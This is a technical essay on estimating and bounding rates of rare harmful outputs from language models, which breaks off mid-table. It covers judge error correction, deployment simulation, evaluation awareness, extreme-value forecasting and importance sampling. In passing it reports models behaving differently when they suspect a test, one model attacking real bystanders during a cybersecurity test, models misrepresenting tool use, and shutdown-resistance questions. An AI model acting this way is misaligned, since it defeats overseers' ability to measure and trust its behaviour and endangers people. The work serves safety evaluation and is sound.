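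Mixing the two counts gives a misleading limit. Four events in 1,640 independent trials would give a 95% upper limit of 0.56%, but that limit is right only if each of the four prompts drew a single harmful response and the five responses to a prompt were independent. Four of 328 prompts gives a limit of 2.8%, which is also valid for the per-response rate because that rate can't exceed the chance of at least one harmful response in five.

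### False alarms and missed harms

Suppose the true harm rate is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. Among a million outputs, ten are severely harmful and about 1,000 harmless ones get flagged. Even if the judge catches all ten, 99% of its flags are false, and the flag rate is about a hundred times the harm rate.

There is a standard correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of severe outputs that it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a flag can arise. Write f for the fraction of outputs flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Then

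f = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term is the severe outputs that the judge catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the harm rate gives

p = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

The correction's denominator is zero if the judge flags severe and harmless outputs at the same rate, and close to zero if the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a weak judge makes the correction unstable and the interval very wide.

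When harms are rare, the corrected rate is unreliable even with an excellent judge, because its numerator is the small difference between the share of outputs flagged and the judge's false-positive rate, which are nearly equal. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks 100,000 outputs, and the true rate is one in 100,000. The judge will flag about 101 outputs, give or take ten. The corrected rate is 12 in 100,000 with 111 flags and minus 10 in 100,000 with 91.

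That calculation assumed that the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice the tester estimates them from a calibration set, a smaller group of outputs that people have labelled. If it contains m₀ harmless outputs and m₁ severe ones, and the test has n independent outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1−f)/n + (1−p)² × Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1−Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

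When p is tiny, errors in the sensitivity have almost no effect because of the p² in the last term, while errors in the specificity are not reduced. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the calibration set between harmful and harmless outputs in a way that shortens the interval. For a rare harm, nearly all the labels would go to harmless outputs. Even then, if the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, measuring it to within a standard error of one in 100,000 would take ten million human labels.

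Calibration sets are much smaller than this. In the study of paper reviews, GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redraws both error rates in every round of resampling, so the final interval reflects the judge's errors as well as the differences between papers. This works when the thing being measured is common. But three false alarms in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, and at those rates false alarms would outnumber real cases of any rare harm.

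Having people read every flagged output is usually better, because it removes the false alarms without requiring an estimate of the specificity. A million outputs would produce about 1,010 flags, which is manageable. This reading doesn't catch the severe outputs that the judge missed. Confirmed severe outputs occur at a rate of Se × p, so the tester can account for the missed ones by dividing the exact limit by a lower limit on the sensitivity.

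Suppose a test of 10,000 independent outputs has no confirmed severe ones, and the judge caught 61 of 70 severe outputs in calibration. The tester needs an upper limit on the confirmed rate and a lower limit on the judge's sensitivity. Either limit can be wrong, so each gets half of the permitted 5% error. The limits are then 0.037% and 77%, and dividing the first by the second gives a harm rate of at most 0.048%. A perfect judge would have given 0.030%, so a judge this accurate raises the limit much less than dependence between prompts can.

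However, a model that produces one severe output in 100,000 won't supply 70 of them for calibration, so testers have to write them or collect them from other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a calibration across models requires the judge to be equally accurate on all of them. A judge that catches crude instructions from an old model may well miss the same information in a newer model's long, careful answer.

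Recent work often uses another method, prediction-powered inference. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random part of the test, and the estimate is

(rate in the human labels) + λ × (judge's flag rate in the whole test − judge's flag rate in the labelled part)

where the weight λ is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. The better the judge's flags track the human labels, the more weight they get.

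Arawjo built this method into free software and, in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), warns researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, the risk of a spurious difference between systems was highest when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly, and this held for many measures of agreement. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and the software gives no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

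Those thresholds suit behaviours that are common enough to appear in the labelled part. If all the labelled outputs are harmless, the labels don't vary, so the judge's flags can't correlate with them. The weight that gives the most precise estimate is then zero, and the estimate itself is also zero. The exact upper limit from 15 harmless labels alone is 18%.

### Linking test prompts to real traffic

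An upper limit on the harm rate for red-team prompts limits the rate in deployment only under an assumption that links the two sets of prompts. For example, if no prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the red team's tests, the deployment rate is at most c times the red-team rate. This is because both rates are averages of each prompt's probability of harm, weighted by how common the prompt is in each setting.

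But c is infinite if users send even one prompt that the red team could never have produced. If one real message in 100,000 contains a jailbreak that the red team missed and that always works, the deployment rate is at least one in 100,000, even if the test found no harmful outputs.

Testers often rely on a looser assumption, that red-team prompts are on average at least as dangerous as ordinary ones. If so, the upper limit calculated from red-team prompts also applies to ordinary use. The assumption is plausible when most traffic is homework and recipes, but red-team data can't confirm it. A developer with access to real conversations can check it more directly.

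### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* is the most thorough published check of this kind. The new model writes new replies in a random sample of recent real conversations. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model with fixed instructions then labels each reply for known kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic and compares the rates with those from the simulation.

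The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. OpenAI excluded business customers, developers who use the model through its programming interface, and conversations with attached files from the study.

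OpenAI compared the simulation with its "challenging prompts", real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

The gap comes from five cases that only the simulation got right. Three of them concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had drawn no unsafe replies from any model and so couldn't predict a change. This is a fair criticism of using such prompts to track rare harms, but the sample is narrow. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely moved, the simulation got 20 right and the challenging prompts got 16.

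Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The table gives some results per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
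| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For harmful content, they were too low in eight of the 11 categories, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. On average, the simulation scored no better than simply assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2. It was closer to the real rate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer in eight.

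The worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI predicted that the rate would fall steeply from the previous model's, to 1.7 per 100,000, but found that it had risen threefold, to 35.2.

Sampling noise can't explain the gap between the forecast and the real rate. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, it was based on about three cases. The exact 95% upper limit for three cases in 200,000 is 3.9 per 100,000, and the real rate was nine times that limit. At the real rate, the simulation should have found about 70 cases.

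To find the cause, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service, and reports that it has since fixed this.

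A developer who turns a simulated rate into a limit for deployment therefore needs to add a margin to the confidence limit, based on earlier comparisons between forecasts and real rates. On this evidence a factor of five would usually be enough, though it would have been far too small for calculator hacking. The real rate also changes over time, and for the typical category it varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

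Agreement between the forecast and measured rates doesn't prove that either is correct. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so if a grader flags a few harmless replies in every 100,000, both rates are too high by the same amount. The measured rate for extremism was 4.6 per 100,000, and such false alarms could account for most of it.

OpenAI set a more cautious limit for misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. With 700,000 replies and no cases, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000. OpenAI instead assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such behaviours at once. This gives a limit of 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times as high. This seems a sensible way to allow for an imperfect search, though the figure of ten appearances is an assumption.

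Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run the simulation on the public WildChat collection. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

Models that use software tools are harder to simulate, because a reply may depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI tested using a second model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. The simulator had access to the original session and a copy of the code. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator ran without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

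### Models that recognise a test

Even with the right prompts, a test can give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. Standard tests are easy to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in each of six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The simulation therefore removes most of the cues that reveal a test, which may be its main advantage over handwritten prompts.

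Newer models can spot a test when asked, and they also think unprompted about whether they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests show oversight getting harder. In 96% of runs of one of those tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

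If a model behaves normally only when it doesn't suspect a test, its outputs when it does suspect one are not evidence about real use. If 96% of the prompts behind 10,000 clean outputs raised suspicion, only 400 outputs would count as evidence, and the upper limit on the rate of severe harmful outputs would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%. Even this limit may be too low, because the prompts that raise no suspicion probably differ from the rest.

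A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where this awareness did change behavior. A judge model then rated whether it had shaped a concrete choice, and concluded that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without both, nobody can correct a measured harm rate for evaluation awareness.

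A model may behave better under test than in real use, which would make the measured rate too low. It can also behave worse under test, which would make the rate too high. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

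Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding a severe output on the grounds that the model suspected a test and would have behaved better had it believed the people were real. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Such an output should therefore stay in the count, but a clean output is weaker evidence of safety when the model suspects a test.

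More sampling doesn't solve the problem. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one strategy once it infers that it is being tested, every output depends on that choice, which limits what all the outputs together can reveal. Outputs across the whole test are then linked in the same way as outputs from a family of prompts that fail together. A tester can compare the harm rate in outputs with and without signs that the model suspects a test. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would offer only limited reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

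## Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts seen

If a test of 1,000 independent outputs finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is still about 0.3%. To estimate lower rates without more prompts, a tester has to get more information from each prompt than a yes/no label and assume something about the untested prompts.

### Elicitation probability

A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that a single response sampled from the model for that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. Two prompts that both drew refusals in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion, yet both get the same yes/no label.

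Differences this large occur. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, they estimated that the elicitation probability of Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording.

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of the risk from n prompts in deployment:

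- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output if users send each prompt once. It equals 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i.

The measures can differ greatly. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

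### What holds for any distribution

The harm rate is the average elicitation probability over all prompts, so any upper limit on the harm rate also applies to this average. Markov's inequality then limits the share of prompts with a high elicitation probability. If the average is one in 10,000, at most 1% of prompts can have an elicitation probability of one in 100 or more, and at most 0.02% can have one of 50% or more.

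This guarantee is valid but weak. Showing that the average probability of harm is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless outputs, and even then up to 0.02% of prompts, or 200 in a million, could produce harm at least half the time.

The aggregate risk is no easier to bound. If a test of m outputs finds no harmful ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/m on the harm rate. At that rate, a deployment of only m independent prompts has a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful output.

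A tester can compare ranks for the worst-query risk, as with severity scores. If the test has 1,000 prompts and the deployment has 100,000 from the same source, there is a 99% chance that the riskiest of the 101,000 prompts appears in deployment. Ranks can't be used to estimate how much riskier that prompt is than anything in the test.

Angell and colleagues avoided assumptions about the tail by using the observed distribution directly. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst case in the other 70% fairly accurately. But this deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both sets. The observed F also reaches 100% at the riskiest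 prompt in the test, so the method gives any riskier prompt a probability of zero.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues assume that the tail has a regular shape, which they extend beyond the test. Their Gumbel-tail method begins with m prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts. The tester measures the elicitation probability p of each and converts it to an elicitation score,

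ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 100 becomes −1.53, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line through the scores can continue as far as necessary and always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The tester then sorts the scores and estimates how rare each of the ten highest is. The usual estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is that a share i/(m+1) of all prompts score higher. Writing S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ, the tester fits a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

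log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the worst of n prompts, the tester finds the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back to a probability.

A straight line in these units means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line puts the one-in-100 prompt at an elicitation probability of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 prompt at one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase:

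| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

No prompt in this test was likely to draw a harmful answer, but the line predicts that, among a million prompts, one will draw a harmful answer about once every 15 tries.

The tester can use the same line to estimate the other two measures. To estimate the behaviour frequency, the tester chooses an elicitation probability and solves for n. In the example, about one prompt in 2.4 billion would have an elicitation probability above 50%. To estimate the aggregate risk, the tester simulates a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities, using the observed distribution for ordinary prompts and the line for prompts rarer than one in m.

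### Why the line might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution, that limit belongs to one of three families. Normal, lognormal and exponential draws lead to the Gumbel family. Draws whose tail probability falls as a power of the value lead to the Fréchet family, and many distributions with a hard upper limit lead to the Weibull family.

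For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the probability of a value above x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

When x is large, the inner exponential is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, the whole expression is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm, −(x−μ)/β, is linear in x.

The theorem doesn't determine which family applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues choose Gumbel by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching through more prompts for a risky one is a little like training for longer, so they expect a similar linear relationship. The analogy makes Gumbel plausible but doesn't prove that it applies.

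The theorem also doesn't give the sample size at which the limit becomes a good approximation. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that log S is curved for normal and lognormal scores, even though their maxima approach a Gumbel distribution. A line fitted to part of such a curve diverges from it as the forecast extends further.

This assumption is still weaker than the three-sigma rule's, because it concerns only the tail of the distribution. But according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), such estimators generally rely on a small number of extreme observations, so their effective sample size is much smaller than the full sample.

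### A direct test of the mean and standard deviation

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a "log-normal" baseline that fits a normal curve to the elicitation scores. From the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, the baseline calculates the expected maximum of n draws, which for 90,000 prompts is about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. This extends the reasoning of the three-sigma rule further into the tail. Under Cantelli's inequality, with the same mean and standard deviation, one prompt in 90,000 could lie 300 standard deviations above the mean, which in practice means an elicitation probability of almost 100%.

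The prompts were requests for 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. For each piece, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers tested these on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained to refuse. Sampling every prompt many times would have taken too much computation, so they mostly measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular sentence containing the information, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. For the behaviour frequency, they used the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it.

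They then split the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the worst prompt in each deployment set and compared the forecast with the measured value. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Behaviour frequency, from 100 prompts | 0.84 (7) | 3.3 (2,000) |
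| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 (6) | 4.0 (11,000) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (330) |

The normal curve did worse than the Gumbel-tail method on every measure. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. It also improved little with more data: going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut its error on worst-query risk by 0.08 powers of ten, compared with 0.68 for the Gumbel-tail method. A hundred scores are enough to estimate a mean and standard deviation fairly well, so most of the normal curve's remaining error probably comes from its shape, which a larger sample doesn't correct.

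The normal curve did worse at forecasting behaviour frequency with more data. This was partly because the researchers made a forecast only when the behaviour was rarer than one in m, so larger test sets meant forecasting rarer behaviours. The Gumbel-tail method still improved slightly.

An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but individual errors varied widely. The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts that extrapolate from 900 prompts to 90,000. The probabilities were also tiny, since a model rarely produces a given sentence word for word.

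A smaller experiment came closer to what a tester wants to know. The researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times on each of 10,000 prompts and counted the outputs that contained the key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing riskier than the test. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the rise above 50% three times out of four. The researchers couldn't run the log-normal baseline here because too many prompts had no harmful outputs, and an elicitation probability of zero has no finite score.

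They also tested behaviour without an attacker, using 100,000 sets of instructions that might give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a role such as sales or medical assistant. The harmful behaviour was choosing the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst case in 24% of forecasts, compared with about 90% for the normal curve. When the score summarised ten questions instead of one, the two methods had similar average errors.

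### What the method takes for granted

Jones and colleagues took their test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. Real attackers change their prompts after seeing a model's replies. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, add that the straight line may reflect the variety of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behaviour. If so, a tester can't reuse a line fitted to one red team's prompts for another's.

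None of the deployments was more than a thousand times larger than its test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts but lacked the resources to check. They acknowledge that using ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to chance, and that the test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the linear trend holds. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so the forecasts are best guesses, not upper limits with a confidence level.

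Even if the tail is perfectly exponential, chance makes the forecast imprecise. The rate at which scores rise with n has a standard error of about a third of its value when estimated from the ten highest scores. In the example, the forecast for a million prompts was 6.5%. It would be 1.7% if scores rose a third more slowly beyond the first 1,000 prompts, and 16% if they rose a third faster.

The elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. A hundred outputs per prompt can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, and Angell and colleagues criticise the shortcut of using a single sentence to represent all the ways a model could give the same information. More efficient estimates for individual prompts would help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own estimates as inputs to this kind of forecast.

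### Tests on newer models

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on eleven newer open models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3. They used 85,601 real WildChat prompts labeled as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's reply began with an offensive word. They used samples of 44 prompts to forecast the worst prompt in larger sets of various sizes, 200 times for each combination.

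For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was between five and 246 times the forecast. The smallest factor came from the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and the largest from the 27-billion-parameter version, but neither model family showed a steady trend with parameter count.

These factors overstate the typical error because they come from each model's worst deployment size. The samples were also very small. The ten highest of 44 scores are nearly a quarter of the sample, too large a share to represent the tail, while the ten highest of 1,000 are the top 1%. On a similar score for Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test were too low on average when the test had 1,000 prompts, but about right when it had 5,000. The first word of a reply is also a poor measure of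 severe harm. Still, real users' prompts are more varied than 100,000 prompts written from one set of instructions, and that variety may be why the forecasts failed here. Neither study covers the frontier models of late 2026.

Schwarzer and Niekum also work out where the errors come from. With ten scores, chance tends to make the forecast slightly too high, while a curved tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, just as it can miss a small second peak in severity scores. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 will probably all come from ordinary prompts, and no line through them can predict the trick's effect.

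No forecaster can recover information that the sample lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They fine-tuned small models so that forecasts from a few prompts would match the highest scores in a larger set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempts on real toxic prompts broke the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training left the replies normal and cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires a large set of scored prompts, so it would mainly help a developer who needs many forecasts for similar prompts.

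### False findings about the shape of a tail

The Gumbel-tail method assumes one tail shape. A more general approach estimates the shape from the data. Above a high enough threshold, the amount by which scores exceed it approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution for a wide range of distributions. The probability that the excess is greater than y is then

(1 + ξy/c)^(−1/ξ)

where c sets the scale and ξ (xi), the tail index, sets the shape. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/c), whose logarithm is the straight line that Jones and colleagues fit. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, with more extreme values than the line predicts, and a negative ξ means a hard upper limit.

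Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether ξ reveals differences between models that simpler statistics miss. Four open models with three to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a comparison of two models had to pass:

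- The two mean scores are practically equal.
- The averages of the worst tenth of scores are practically equal.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution.
- The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points.

A pair that passed counted as different only if the confidence intervals for ξ didn't overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

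A pilot with 2,000 prompts shows why the sample-size check matters. When Zhou added random noise to one model's inputs, ξ appeared to rise by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, and by the standard formula Zhou gives, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.25. The apparent effect was therefore barely larger than its standard error. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 would take about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

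The larger runs produced another false result, caused by the scoring scale. All four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected the distribution for three of them. Raising the threshold changed the estimate for one model to −1.01. Detoxify's scores can't exceed 1, and many very different toxic texts score just below that limit. When Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1−s)), which has no upper limit, the distribution fitted all four models at the 99th percentile, with ξ between −0.18 and zero.

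The choice of threshold could also have produced a false finding. On the new scale, one pair of models differed significantly when the threshold was the 97th percentile, but no pair did at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th, so the stability check rejected that difference.

No pair showed a difference in ξ that passed every check. This is only weak evidence that tail shape is uninformative, because just one of the six pairs had averages similar enough for a comparison. Its difference was 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and Zhou's simulations detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The false findings along the way are more instructive than this null result.

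### Which warnings apply to the Gumbel-tail method

Zhou's warning about sample size applies in full, because Jones and colleagues estimate a slope from ten scores. They avoid the large standard error of ξ by fixing it at zero, but that assumption may be wrong. If the true ξ of the elicitation scores is positive, the forecasts will eventually be too low, and the error will grow with the deployment. Zhou's values near zero on the corrected scale are mildly encouraging, but they describe the toxicity of completions, not elicitation probabilities.

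The warning about capped scores only partly applies to elicitation probabilities. They can't exceed 1 either, but the transform −log(−log p) removes the limit before the fit, much as Zhou's transform does. Removing the limit may not be enough if scores bunch together below it. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the elicitation transform to Detoxify scores of WildChat prompts and found that the forecasts were still too high on average, though in a safety test that is at least better than forecasts that are too low.

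Choosing how many top scores to use is the same as choosing a threshold. Jones and colleagues used ten throughout, so they couldn't have picked the number that suited each dataset. But ten is the top 10% of 100 scores and the top 1% of 1,000, and the result can depend heavily on how many scores are used. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 500 scores instead of ten on one measure of WildChat replies, the average forecast error grew about sixfold.

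A tester can check for several of these problems before relying on a forecast. With 10,000 scored prompts, the tester can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the highest score among the other 9,000, and repeat this with different splits and different numbers of top scores. Large errors or unstable forecasts are a good reason not to extend the line to a million prompts. Accurate, stable forecasts support the line only up to about 10,000 prompts, and the test can't detect a kind of prompt missing from all 10,000.

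## Sampling methods that make rare harms easier to measure

Forecasting from the riskiest prompts requires an elicitation probability for every tested prompt. A tester can estimate this probability by counting harmful outputs, but if a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, seeing ten of them takes about 100,000 outputs. Several newer methods can estimate it from far fewer outputs. Some also give rigorous lower limits, but none yet gives a better upper limit than counting.

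### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from a less safe variant of the model, in which the harm is common, and then corrects for the difference between the variant and the original model.

Suppose the real model answers a certain prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and the variant does so half the time. The tester samples 1,000 outputs from the variant, and the judge labels about 500 of them harmful. The tester then weights each harmful output by the real model's probability of writing exactly that output, divided by the variant's. The tester can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

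If 500 of 1,000 outputs sampled from the variant are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely to come from the variant as from the real model, each has a weight of 0.0002. The estimated rate for the real model is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3% of its value. Reaching that precision by counting harmful outputs from the real model would take ten million outputs.

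In general, let t(x) be the probability that the real model writes output x, and v(x) the probability that the variant does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n outputs is

Z = (1/n) × the sum of h(x) × t(x)/v(x)

The variant writes x with probability v(x), which cancels the v(x) in the weight. Z is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true elicitation probability, p, meaning that its average over many runs equals p. This requires only that the variant can write every harmful output that the real model can write.

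### Tests on five small models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on their five models and 313 harmful requests, for which they had direct counts from 10,000 answers each. They re-estimated each elicitation probability from 1,000 outputs of a less safe variant of the model, and most estimates agreed with the counts. Across their experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts, importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

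The comparison left out requests that drew no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so it tests the method only down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Counts are also imprecise at such low rates. For example, ten harmful outputs in 10,000 tries give a two-sided 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Counting can't confirm much lower estimates, such as the five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero with the original wording and 14% with another, so a weighted estimate, like a count, can be zero.

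All five are small open-weight models with one to 14 billion parameters, and they answered single questions without reasoning first. The method is harder to apply to longer outputs because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. Frontier models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and conversations but don't test them.

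### When the largest weights are missing

The exact binomial limit applies when each output counts as 0 or 1. In importance sampling, each harmful output counts as its weight, so the total isn't binomial. A tester might instead use the spread of the observed weights to put a three-sigma interval around Z, but this interval can fail badly.

Suppose that harmful answers to a prompt take two forms:

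| Form of answer | Real model | Less safe variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
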